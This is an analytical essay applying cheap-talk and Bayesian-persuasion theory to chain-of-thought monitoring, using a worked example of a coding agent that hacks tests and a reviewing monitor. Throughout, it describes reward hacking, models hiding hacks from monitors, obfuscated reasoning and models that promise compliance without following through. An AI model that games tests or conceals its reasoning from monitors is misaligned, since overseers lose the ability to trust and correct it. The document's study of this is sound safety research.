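# When an AI's reasoning reports stay informative: cheap talk, persuasion and chain-of-thought monitoring

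## Reasoning reports, monitors and the pressures of training

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes as it works toward an answer or action. Many current AI models write one on most tasks. Their developers read this text, or have software read it, for signs that a model intends to cheat, sabotage its task or otherwise misbehave. This is called chain-of-thought monitoring, and its usefulness depends on how closely the text matches what the model goes on to do.

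Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a similar problem, namely what a decision maker can learn from an informed party who may have reasons to mislead. Their theory of strategic communication offers exact definitions and some sharp results. The theory fits language models imperfectly, partly because a model's reasoning did not start out as a message to anyone.

### How reinforcement learning shapes the text

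Researchers first got models to produce chains of thought by prompting them. A model does better on hard problems when it writes out its reasoning, because a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all leading models) performs only a limited number of computing steps for each piece of text it produces. Later steps can use the intermediate results it has written down, so the text serves as working memory. Some researchers therefore expect that models will have to reason in visible text on hard tasks.

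Developers train reasoning models to write at length before answering. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), they usually fine-tune a model on long worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In rough outline, during reinforcement learning on a programming task, the model writes its reasoning and then its code, and a program scores the code by running it against a set of tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring sequences more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These sequences include the reasoning as well as the code. OpenAI reports in its documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking that models trained this way learn to try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes.

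In the pure version of this process, nobody grades the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organizations, compares the reasoning text to a model's internal activations, because training shapes it only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training punishes in the answer. For example, a model might lose reward for admitting to a user that it had rigged a test, but it would not lose any for planning the rigging in its chain of thought. Models have written phrases as blunt as "Let's hack" in their reasoning before doing so.

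### What a monitor does with it

A monitor is the person or model that reads the chain of thought and decides whether to let a run through or examine it more closely. The chain of thought can be considered a report to the monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, notes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one frontier model watch another's actions and reasoning text. When something looks wrong, the system can block the action, substitute a safer one or call in a human.

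OpenAI runs a monitor of this kind on its own agents. According to AINews, it reviews the full record of each session, including every chain of thought and tool call, assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end, and alerts security staff to possible anomalies. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that, for existing models, reading the reasoning can catch far more than reading actions and outputs alone.

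Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behavior from its reasoning report. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover predictions from actions, outputs and any other available evidence. Under either definition, an incomplete report can still be worth reading. The dangerous error is to trust a report too much because it shows no sign of misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues warn that such a report is weak evidence that the model behaved well if the model could have done its scheming in its activations.

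### A coding agent and its reviewer

A small example lets us calculate with these ideas. A coding agent works through programming tasks and hacks in 30% of runs, meaning that it earns its reward by a route the task's author did not intend, such as writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. The monitor reads the agent's report and either approves the run or reviews it. It loses 1 point for each review, 5 for approving a hack, and none for approving an honest run. A review always finds a hack if there is one. The numbers are invented, and real reviews miss things, but it is common to have to weigh the burden of checking against the greater harm of a mistake.

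If the monitor thinks a run is a hack with probability *p*, approving it has an expected loss of 5*p*, while reviewing it has a loss of 1 whether or not it is a hack. The monitor therefore reviews when 5*p* > 1, that is, when the chance of a hack exceeds 20%. Without a report, it has only the base rate of 30%. Approving every run would then lose 1.5 per run on average, so it reviews every run and loses 1. A monitor that knew the truth would review only the 30% of runs with hacks and approve the rest, for an average loss of 0.3. A report can therefore reduce the average loss by at most 0.7 per run.

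In the theory's terms, the agent is the *sender*, which has the information and sends a report, and the monitor is the *receiver*, which reads the report and acts. The monitor's *prior* is its belief before reading, here 30%. Its *posterior* is its belief after reading, which it calculates by Bayes' rule from how often hacked and honest runs produce that report. A report is *informative* if reading it can make the posterior differ from the prior.

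Suppose honest runs never contain a confession and a quarter of hacks do. A confession then proves that the run is a hack. Silence lowers the chance of a hack from 30% to about 24% (22.5 silent hacks among every 92.5 silent runs). That is still above the threshold, so the monitor keeps reviewing every run at a cost of 1 each, and the report saves nothing even though it is informative. If half the hacks contain confessions, the chance of a hack after silence falls to about 18%, and approving silent runs becomes worthwhile. The expected cost per run drops to 0.90, with 0.15 from reviewing confessed hacks and 0.75 from missing silent ones. The saving of 0.10 is the report's *decision value*, the amount by which it lowers the monitor's expected cost. The *confession rate*, the share of hacks that the report reveals, was 25% in the first case and 50% in the second.

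These calculations took the agent's habits as given, but those habits might not last once the agent, or whatever shapes it, responds to the monitor. An *equilibrium* is a pair of rules, one for what the sender says in each situation and one for what the receiver does after each message, such that neither side could do better by changing only its own rule. A game can have several equilibria, including a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

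Suppose training rewards the agent for every approved run. On honest runs, approval is then best for both the agent and the monitor. On the other 30%, the agent does better if the monitor approves, but the monitor does better if it reviews. An agent that confesses half its hacks loses reward on each one it confesses, and training that can act on this loss will tend to lower the confession rate.

### How training pushes on the report

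Optimization pressure is any training signal, direct or indirect, that makes some reports more likely than others. The simplest case is a reward computed from the report itself. Developers may use one because they want reasoning that is shorter, uses only valid steps, follows a certain style or contains nothing offensive. In the coding example, if the grader subtracts points whenever the text mentions rigging the tests, the agent can recover those points equally well by no longer rigging the tests or by rigging them without saying so.

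For this reason, the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, since public readers would give companies a reason to sanitize it. Neither the Forum nor Korbak and colleagues want an absolute ban on such training. Supervising the reasoning might make models think in safer ways and help with tasks whose results are hard to grade, so a developer could reasonably accept some loss of monitorability.

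Developers can also put direct pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. The harm from such an error depends on how much the exposed reasoning affected the reward, because if it had no effect, the error put no pressure on the reasoning.

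Hiding the reasoning from the grader does not remove all the pressure on it. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training one can change the other. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too. And because each piece of text depends on what came before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case the reward for the output also reinforces the reasoning. If human raters see the chain of thought while they judge answers, their preferences about reasoning can also influence the reward model trained on their ratings. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, report that reasoning can become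 obfuscated even without any pressure against it.

Repeated selection is slower and harder to spot. Suppose a developer uses a monitor to find hacks during training, repairs the flawed tasks that allowed them and trains again. No single run rewards leaving hacks out of the reasoning. But the monitor finds the flaws whose exploitation shows up in the reasoning, so the flaws that survive each round of repairs are disproportionately the ones that models exploit without any sign of it there. Korbak and colleagues describe this as a possible evolutionary pressure across training runs. It is awkward because it comes from using the monitor for the purpose that makes it valuable.

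Drift differs from concealment in that training can make a model's reasoning harder to read without favoring hiding anything. Earlier training methods drew nearly all their signal from text that humans had written or judged, which kept models close to ordinary language. Reinforcement learning on outcomes lacks this constraint, so if an odd shorthand helps a model reach correct answers, training will strengthen it. Earlier experiments had already shown language models drifting away from legible English under outcome-based rewards. A monitor that learned the shorthand would lose no information, but one that reads only English would. The standard economic models don't account for this loss because they assume that the receiver knows what the sender's messages mean.

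They also assume that a sender can send whatever message it likes, but a model may lack that ability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Stronger base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. A model with poor control over its chain of thought may reveal information even when it would benefit from withholding it, and this protection weakens as control improves.

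### Who is the sender?

The coding example treated the agent as the sender. This modeling choice matters because the two main branches of the theory, cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion, differ only in whether the sender can commit, as *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) explains. In cheap talk, the sender learns the facts and then says whatever suits it. The message is non-binding and unverifiable, and sending it carries no direct penalty. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a rule for what it will say before seeing the facts, and the receiver knows the rule.

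If the sender is the model within a single run, cheap talk seems the natural fit. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for models that give advice, because such a model speaks after seeing the relevant input and cannot bind itself to a policy that an outsider could verify. A coding agent is in much the same position, except that the textbook sender knows the facts before speaking, whereas the agent may discover the hack halfway through its reasoning. The agent may therefore be working out its plan in the text as well as reporting it.

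A model may also choose little within a run, since its weights are fixed and training has already set its tendency to confess. The training process could therefore be the sender, and here the literature disagrees. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, study a sender that is a simple reinforcement learner. It keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each situation, mostly sends the messages with the best estimates and occasionally tries one at random. The receiver knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally to it, but cannot tell when a particular message is an experiment. They argue that such a learner can only implement cheap talk, because when it tries something new, it sees only how a receiver who expects the old policy reacts, not how the receiver would react to the new policy as a whole.

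Suppose that during training the coding agent happens to hack and keep quiet about it. The monitor still treats silence as a sign of an honest run, so it approves, and the reward reinforces the silence. As silent hacks become more common, silence stops being good evidence of honesty, and the monitor begins to review honest runs too. A sender able to commit to a policy would have considered that loss of trust in advance. The learner that Calvano and colleagues describe does not, because it ignores how changing its policy in one situation affects its payoffs in others. Even so, its messages need not become uninformative. For opposed interests, Calvano and colleagues prove that no stable outcome exists, and in their simulations the sender's language keeps changing while staying highly informative.

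*The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues instead that Bayesian persuasion is a better match than babbling for models trained on human preferences. On its account, training selects the text that earns the most approval, and approval goes with the user's belief that the model has complied, so the result is a signal designed to persuade. The paper is right that training settles the rule for speaking before any particular run begins. But Bayesian persuasion also requires a receiver who knows the rule and discounts the message accordingly, and a reward model with fixed weights does no discounting. Training against such a model can therefore find text that misleads it more than a receiver who understood the rule would allow. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that their result is limited too, because their learner stores a separate estimate for every pair of situation and message, unlike a large neural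 network. Much seems to depend on how quickly the monitor adapts, since one that is frozen throughout training doesn't adjust to the model's messages as a player in either game would.

The remaining candidate is the developer, which is best placed to commit because it chooses the training rule before any run and can publish it. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) assumes instead that the AI can commit. In its model, a misaligned AI picks the signaling scheme that best serves its goals, and the human knows the scheme. It is hard to see how an AI could bind itself in that way, but a developer does something close to it by promising not to base rewards on the chain of thought. A developer that also runs the monitor has every reason to want informative reports, but it may not be able to keep its promise. Redwood Research lists cases where the chain of thought was accidentally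 exposed to rewards, which suggests that good intentions are not enough. A regulator or customer also has to rely on a developer with a product to sell for an account of how the model was trained, and must judge that account as well as the model's report.

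## Cheap talk: what unverifiable reports can convey

A cheap-talk report can still be useful if the agent and the monitor have similar goals. How similar those goals must be depends partly on the monitor's options, and one of the hardest cases is when the monitor can choose only between approval and review.

### When every run seeks approval

Suppose training has left the agent seeking approval on every run, whether it hacked the task or did it honestly. It seeks approval only in the sense that its habits shift toward whatever wins approval. The monitor knows those habits but not what happened in the run it is reviewing. In any equilibrium, the monitor does no better by reading the report than by ignoring it.

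If one of the agent's reports led to approval more often than another, every run that used the less successful report would do better to switch. No run gains by switching in an equilibrium, so every report in use must have the same chance of approval. Since the monitor has only two actions, this means it responds to every report in the same way. That response must be the monitor's best one after each report. But the monitor's beliefs after the various reports average out to its prior, so a response that is best after every report is also best for a monitor that has read none of them. The monitor would do just as well if it ignored the reports, so their decision value is zero.

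With the example's numbers, the monitor reviews every run, at a loss of 1. Approving every run would require the chance of a hack to be at most 20% after every report, but these chances must average to the prior of 30%. Randomizing between approval and review would require a chance of exactly 20% after every report, which is impossible for the same reason.

The monitor's beliefs can still shift a little, as they do when the agent confesses a quarter of its hacks. The monitor still reviews every run, so the agent has no reason to change how it reports, and this is an equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, says that games where the sender always prefers the same one of two actions have only uninformative equilibria. This is right about the receiver's actions, but not quite right about its beliefs.

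*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) applies the same logic to senders who want the same thing whatever the facts are. When a think tank wants a reform passed and a lawmaker can only pass it or not, neither does better with the think tank's advice than without it. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* shows more generally that when the receiver has two actions, the sender's best equilibrium is either babbling, where messages carry no information, or one in which the sender recommends whichever action it prefers and the receiver complies. An agent that always prefers approval would recommend approval on every run, so the monitor would learn nothing. The report can be useful only if the agent sometimes prefers a review.

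### How training wears down an honest report

An agent may start out more honest than this. Suppose it confesses every hack when training begins, and training then rewards it for each approved run. The monitor reviews confessed hacks and approves silent runs. At a confession rate of *c*, it pays 0.3*c* per run for reviews and 5 × 0.3(1 − *c*) for the hacks it misses, which adds up to

1.5 − 1.2*c*.

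Reviewing every run gives a loss of 1, while relying on the report gives a loss of 1.5 − 1.2*c*. Relying on the report therefore makes sense only if *c* is at least 5/12, or about 42%. Above this threshold, the report's decision value is 1.2*c* − 0.5. Below it, the monitor reviews every run and the report has no decision value.

If each round of training removes a tenth of the remaining confessions, the decision value falls from 0.70 to 0.58, 0.47 and 0.37 over the first three rounds. After eight rounds it is 0.02, and after nine it is zero, although the agent still confesses 39% of its hacks. Someone tracking only the confession rate would see a steady decline and nothing unusual at the ninth round. The agent's approval rate rises from 70% to 87% over the first eight rounds, then drops to zero in the ninth.

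What happens next depends on whether the monitor adapts. If it does, it reviews silent runs as well as confessed ones, so the model no longer gains from silence and the pressure on the report disappears. The confession rate may then settle just below 5/12, where the report still contains real confessions but doesn't help the monitor decide what to review. If the rate rose above 5/12 again, the monitor would go back to approving silent runs and the pressure would return. If the monitor doesn't adapt, it keeps approving silent runs while the confessions disappear, and its average loss rises to 1.5 per run, 50% more than if it had ignored the report and reviewed everything. This second path is a real possibility. Anwar and colleagues trained a model against a monitor, and the model learned to pair genuine-looking reasoning with hacked output.

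The threshold depends on how harmful a missed hack is. Suppose hacks make up a share *p* of runs, the model confesses a share *c* of them, and missing one is as bad as doing *L* reviews. The report then has decision value only when *c* exceeds (*pL* − 1)/(*p*(*L* − 1)). At *p* = 30%, raising *L* from 5 to 50 raises the threshold from 42% to 95%, so a report that is useful when missed hacks do little harm can be useless when they do a lot. If hacks are rarer, there may be no threshold. For example, when *p* is 10% and *L* is 5, the monitor approves runs by default, and each confession prevents a loss equal to 4 reviews. The report's value then shrinks in proportion to *c* and reaches zero only when the model stops confessing, because the monitor keeps approving runs without a confession.

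The 5/12 threshold also applies when the agent chooses its reports strategically. Suppose the agent's aims vary from run to run, so that in a share *c* of hacks it would rather have the monitor review its work, perhaps because it took the shortcut by mistake, and in the rest it wants approval. The two-action result in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* implies that the agent can do no better than recommend the action it prefers. The monitor will follow that recommendation only if *c* is at least 5/12. Below that share, too many hacks go unreported for the monitor to trust a run that reports none.

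### When interests partly agree

Real conflicts of interest are often milder than this. Suppose the monitor gives each run a score *a* for how much of the task the agent completed. The true figure ω is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent observes it. The monitor's loss is (*a* − ω)², which is smallest when the score is accurate. The agent's loss is (*a* − ω − *b*)², which is smallest when the score is too high by *b*, the bias. Scores above that point increase the agent's loss, perhaps because later steps that build on an overrated run will fail.

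This is the simplest version of the model that Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, introduced, usually known as the Crawford–Sobel model. Exact reports cannot survive in it. If the monitor took every figure at face value, an agent at 0.50 with a bias of 0.04 would write 0.54 and get exactly what it wanted. (Exactness can survive when the truth itself comes in coarse steps. If it can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, overstating by a whole step overshoots the agent's aim, and honesty holds for biases up to ⅛.)

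Vaguer reports can be credible. Between any two scores it could obtain, the agent prefers the one closer to ω + *b*, so there is a cutoff value of ω below which it prefers the lower score and above which it prefers the higher one. The runs that receive the same score therefore form an unbroken range, or *cell*, and the report in effect identifies the cell. The number of cells is finite because the scores must be at least 2*b* apart. At the cutoff, the agent's ideal score is *b* above the truth and halfway between the two scores. The lower score is an average over runs below the cutoff, so it cannot exceed the cutoff and must be at least *b* below the halfway point.

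The width of the cells follows from the same indifference. Let one cell run from *x* to *y* and the next from *y* to *z*. The monitor's best score for each is its midpoint, (*x* + *y*)/2 and (*y* + *z*)/2. A run exactly at *y* is indifferent between them when its ideal score is halfway between the two:

*y* + *b* = (*x* + 2*y* + *z*)/4.

Rearranging gives

*z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*.

Each cell is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* cells and the lowest has width *w*, the widths sum to *Nw* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. The lowest cell needs a positive width, so *N* cells are possible only if

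*N*(*N* − 1) < 1/(2*b*).

A two-cell equilibrium exists only when the bias *b* is below ¼; otherwise, only babbling is left. Crawford and Sobel prove the corresponding result for a broader class of preferences. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) later corrected errors in the proof without changing the theorem.

For a bias of 0.04, *N*(*N* − 1) must be below 12.5, which allows four cells, with widths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The monitor's expected loss is the sum of the cubed widths divided by 12, or about 0.013. Under babbling, the monitor scores every run 0.5 and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, so the report removes about 84% of the loss. For a bias of 0.12, there are two cells, with widths 0.26 and 0.74, and the expected loss is about 0.035. The agent can then tell the monitor only whether the run falls in roughly the bottom quarter.

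| Bias *b* | Most cells possible | Boundaries between cells | Monitor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.078 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The narrow cells are at the low end of the scale. An agent with an upward bias has little reason to understate its work, so the monitor can take a poor self-assessment almost literally, while a good one covers a wide range of runs. The incentive to exaggerate also hurts the agent. At a bias of 0.12 its expected loss is about 0.050, compared with 0.014 if it could report the exact truth and be believed.

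How well this model fits a trained agent depends on whether the agent's reward ever falls as the score rises. If a higher score always brings more reward, every report in use must earn the same score, and a monitor that sets each score to the average truth behind the report will give every run 0.5, which is babbling again. A small fixed bias therefore fits such an agent poorly. The Crawford–Sobel figures apply when something limits how far above the deserved score the agent's reward keeps rising.

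They also assume that the players find the most informative equilibrium. With a bias of 0.04 there are four equilibria, with one, two, three and four cells, and the monitor's losses are 0.083, 0.022, 0.014 and 0.013. Most of the benefit comes from moving from one cell to two. The usual methods for choosing among equilibria rule out implausible reactions to messages nobody sends. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey that shares the 1982 paper's title, explains that these methods rule nothing out in cheap talk, because every equilibrium outcome can arise in an equilibrium where senders use all the messages. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) proposes a criterion that compares whole equilibria and can sometimes choose among them even in cheap talk.

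Sobel and Crawford favored the equilibrium with the most cells because both sides prefer it before the facts are known. Wolitzky presents a further argument, from Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), that an agent biased upward should be able to admit credibly that its run is the worst possible. An equilibrium fails this test if an agent with the worst run would rather admit it than accept what the equilibrium gives it. At a bias of 0.04, that agent wants to receive 0.04. Under babbling it receives 0.5, so it would rather admit to a zero. In the four-cell equilibrium it receives 0.005, which is closer to 0.04 than zero is, so it has no reason to admit it. The equilibria with two and three cells also fail.

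Learning may also lead away from babbling. Calvano and colleagues show that with no bias, a reinforcement learner that starts out babbling earns more by making its messages slightly informative, so babbling cannot last. None of this helps in the approval game, where no equilibrium is better for the monitor than babbling. Language models also don't have to play any of these equilibria. The eight that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested revealed considerably more than the theory allows.

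### Reports about where to look

An agent with fixed aims can sometimes be useful to a receiver with more than two actions. Lipnowski and Ravid use the example of a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and only a think tank knows which one it is. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if it is at least 75% likely to be the good one. The think tank values reform 2 at 2, reform 1 at 1 and the status quo at 0, whichever reform is good.

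If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. But suppose it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right exactly 75% of the time, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent between passing it and not. The lawmaker passes it half the time, so recommending it earns the think tank 1 on average, the same as recommending reform 1, which always passes. The think tank no longer gains by misleading the lawmaker, because it has made its favorite message less informative. Lipnowski and Ravid describe this as gaining credibility by degrading self-serving information.

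In Wolitzky's version of the example, the lawmaker gains ⅓ from a good reform and loses 1 from a bad one. The advice is worth 1/9 on average, a third of what knowing the truth would be worth. All of this value comes from recommendations of reform 1, since the lawmaker only breaks even on the other recommendation.

Giving the coding monitor a third option, such as a light check between approval and full review, would not make the agent's reports informative. The agent's reward falls steadily as the monitor becomes more suspicious, so reports that earn the same reward still have to lead to the same treatment. The think tank, by contrast, does worst when the lawmaker is unsure, because certainty in either direction leads to a reform and the think tank prefers any reform to none.

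Suppose every run by a coding agent contains a shortcut in one of two modules, and the monitor can inspect either module or reject the whole run. An agent that does worst when the monitor rejects the run, and is indifferent between the two inspections, can credibly name the right module. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) shows that experts with known motives can credibly make such comparisons across several dimensions. In a simple case that Wolitzky works through, a buyer knows that a seller wants to sell one of two products but doesn't mind which. When the seller tells the buyer which is better, the chance of a sale rises from ½ to ⅔.

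This kind of communication is fragile, however. If the agent gained slightly more from an inspection of the first module, it would always name that one. To make its messages informative again, it would have to randomize in a finely balanced way, as the think tank does, mixing its messages in proportions that depend on facts it doesn't care about. Wolitzky notes that small private preferences between outcomes should determine the messages instead, and considers it an open question whether these equilibria are robust. Training makes this concern more serious because it can amplify small differences in reward over many runs. Even when the agent's message does identify the right module, it only helps a monitor that already knows there is a shortcut to find.

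### Reputation and the well-meaning agent

The discussion so far has treated each report in isolation, but in practice a monitor sees the same model many times and sometimes learns later what happened. This can encourage honesty. In Sobel (1985) and Bénabou and Laroque (1992), an adviser whose interests oppose the listener's sometimes tells the truth to build trust and sometimes lies to exploit it. Both papers assume that a well-meaning adviser is always honest. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) drops that assumption and finds that concern for reputation can make the well-meaning adviser lie.

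The argument also applies to an agent that reports on the tests it has to pass. Suppose the tests are as likely to be faulty as sound, and the agent's evidence about this is right 75% of the time. The monitor decides how far to relax the tests. The agent is equally likely to share the monitor's aims or to be biased, in which case it always wants the tests relaxed, faulty or not. The monitor then learns whether the tests were faulty, and the agent advises on a second, similar decision.

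In the second round, neither kind of agent has a reason to protect its reputation. The well-meaning agent reports honestly and the biased one always calls the tests faulty, so the more the monitor trusts the agent, the more weight it gives to a report of faults. Both kinds of agent therefore want the monitor to trust them before the second round begins.

Now suppose that in the first round, too, the well-meaning agent is honest and the biased one always reports a fault. If the agent calls the tests faulty and is wrong, the chance that it is well-meaning falls from 50% to 20%. If it is right, the chance still falls, to 43%, because biased agents make that report more often. If it calls the tests sound, the chance rises to 100%, even if the report is mistaken. A well-meaning agent that has found a real fault therefore has a reason not to report it, so that the monitor will listen to the agent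 later.

This distortion reinforces itself because the more often well-meaning agents call faulty tests sound, the less the monitor infers from that report, and the less harm each false report does to the current decision. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough compared with the current one, the monitor learns nothing from the first report about whether the tests are faulty or what kind of agent sent it.

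Reputation can restrain biased advisers, and it helps the listener identify them. Morris finds that these benefits may or may not outweigh the lost honesty, depending on the model's parameters. The complete loss of information is certain only when the current decision matters relatively little, so it is less harmful than it first appears.

Morris's result for the first round doesn't depend on why the adviser cares about its reputation, so it could apply even to a model rewarded one run at a time, which may have no stake in future trust. A grader that penalizes text typical of misaligned models would create the same incentive within a single run. If hacking agents often justify themselves by complaining about the tests, training with such a grader will also teach honest agents not to mention tests that really are broken.

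The result depends on what the agent wants and knows. An agent that valued honesty for its own sake would be less inclined to distort its reports. If the agent's evidence were never wrong, the monitor could treat any false report as proof of bias, and an agent that cared enough about the future would tell the truth. Concern for its reputation could also keep the agent honest if it could later prove what evidence it had seen, because a lie would then damage its reputation more than an unwelcome truth would.

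## Commitment: persuasion by the sender and restraint by the reader

In the coding example, an agent that wants approval on every run never gets it, because a monitor that knows this ignores the agent's reports and reviews everything. The agent would do better if it could commit, before any run, to confessing some of its hacks. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how a sender that can commit in this way would do so. A reader can also commit, by promising to make less use of a report than it could, and some AI developers make roughly this promise.

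### The best split of the prior

Kamenica and Gentzkow begin with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must by law report the results in full. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. A fully accurate investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that produces a finding of guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. A finding of guilt is then correct half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts in 60% of cases, despite knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

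The judge's posteriors, weighted by how often each arises, must average to the prior. Here the judge is certain of innocence in 40% of cases and thinks guilt 50% likely in the rest, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit on what a sender can lead a rational receiver to believe, since any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some reporting rule. The sender can therefore choose the best such set first and then work out the rule that produces it.

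In the coding example, the monitor approves a run if it thinks a hack is at most 20% likely, and the agent tries to get as many runs approved as possible. The monitor's estimates must average out to the prior of 30%, so the agent does best if approved runs sit at exactly 20% and the rest at 100%. If a share *A* of runs is at 20%, then 0.2*A* + (1 − *A*) = 0.3, which gives *A* = 87.5%. The agent achieves this by reporting "clean" on every honest run and on 7/12 of hacks, and confessing the other 5/12. Out of 100 runs, 70 honest ones and 17.5 hacks are then reported as "clean". The monitor is just willing to approve these, so approvals rise from zero to 87.5%.

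The monitor gains nothing from this. Its expected loss per run is 0.125 from reviewing the confessed hacks plus 5 × 0.175 = 0.875 from the hacks it misses, for a total of 1, the same as if it reviewed every run. The reports are informative, since a clean report lowers the chance of a hack from 30% to 20%, but at 20% the monitor does no better by approving the run than by reviewing it. The agent confesses 5/12 of its hacks, the smallest share at which the monitor is willing to approve runs with clean reports.

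Kamenica and Gentzkow also show how to find the sender's best payoff from a graph. For the coding agent, the graph plots the approval rate against the monitor's belief that a run contains a hack. The rate is 1 for beliefs up to 20% and 0 above that. A string stretched over the top of this graph runs straight from full approval at 20% to none at 100%. At the prior of 30%, the string's height is 0.875, which is the highest approval rate the agent can achieve. If only 10% of runs contained hacks, the string would lie on the graph at the prior. The monitor would already approve every run, so a committed agent would confess nothing.

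A stricter monitor gets more information but is no better off. If a missed hack costs as much as 50 reviews, the agent has to confess 95% of its hacks to get any approvals. It then gets approval 71% of the time, and the monitor's expected cost is still 1. This is an example of Kamenica and Gentzkow's point that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce communication. The less the monitor minds missed hacks, the closer its preferences are to those of the agent, which doesn't mind them at all, and the less the agent needs to tell it.

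These figures assume that the monitor approves when it is indifferent between approval and review. This assumption has little effect on them, because an agent that confessed 43% of its hacks would make approval strictly better for the monitor and still get approval on 87.1% of runs. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that the sender's payoff usually doesn't depend on how the receiver breaks ties. In finite models, this holds if every action that is ever optimal is the only optimal action at some belief. Approval and review both meet this condition.

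The 87.5% figure is useful even when the agent cannot commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much from persuasion with commitment as from any other form of communication with the same receiver. If 30% of runs are hacks and a monitor approves more than 87.5% of runs, more than a fifth of the approved runs must be hacks. Anyone who knows the base rate can therefore tell from the approval rate that such a monitor approves runs too readily.

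### Does a trained model commit?

The theory assumes that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known. Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where this is roughly true. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the accused, and major medical journals accept a clinical trial only if its investigators registered the design before enrolling patients. A school that adopts a coarse grading policy also fits, because it knows how each student did before it issues a grade, but its policy limits what the grade can convey.

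Hasani Balyani and colleagues prefer cheap talk for language models partly because a model sends its message after seeing its input. The school example weakens this argument, because the school also sends its message after seeing its input and still commits. Commitment depends on whether the sender can change its rule once it knows the facts, and a deployed model cannot. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) treats fixing a model version's weights and deploying it as the act of commitment.

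Their other argument, that no outsider can verify the rule, is harder to dismiss. Collina and colleagues assume that users learn a model's rule from how it has responded to them and to others. Those responses are only samples of its behavior, so users have to infer the rest. A model that confesses its hacks when it recognizes a test and hides them otherwise is following a fixed rule, but a monitor that relies on test results will infer the wrong one. A deployed model therefore meets the requirement that the rule be fixed, but not necessarily the requirement that the reader know it.

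*The Compliance Gap* argues for persuasion on the grounds that training shapes a model's text to raise the user's belief that the model has complied. But any strategic sender wants to shift beliefs, so this doesn't distinguish persuasion from cheap talk. The paper's own results also fit persuasion poorly. In its experiments, six models were told to open files one at a time. In 60 sessions with no special framing, the models agreed to do so at least 90% of the time and never did it. A user who knew this would give the promise no weight, because posteriors that average to a zero chance of compliance must all be zero. The prosecutor can persuade a judge who knows the rule, whereas these models could persuade only users who didn't know their habits, which looks more like babbling to a trusting audience.

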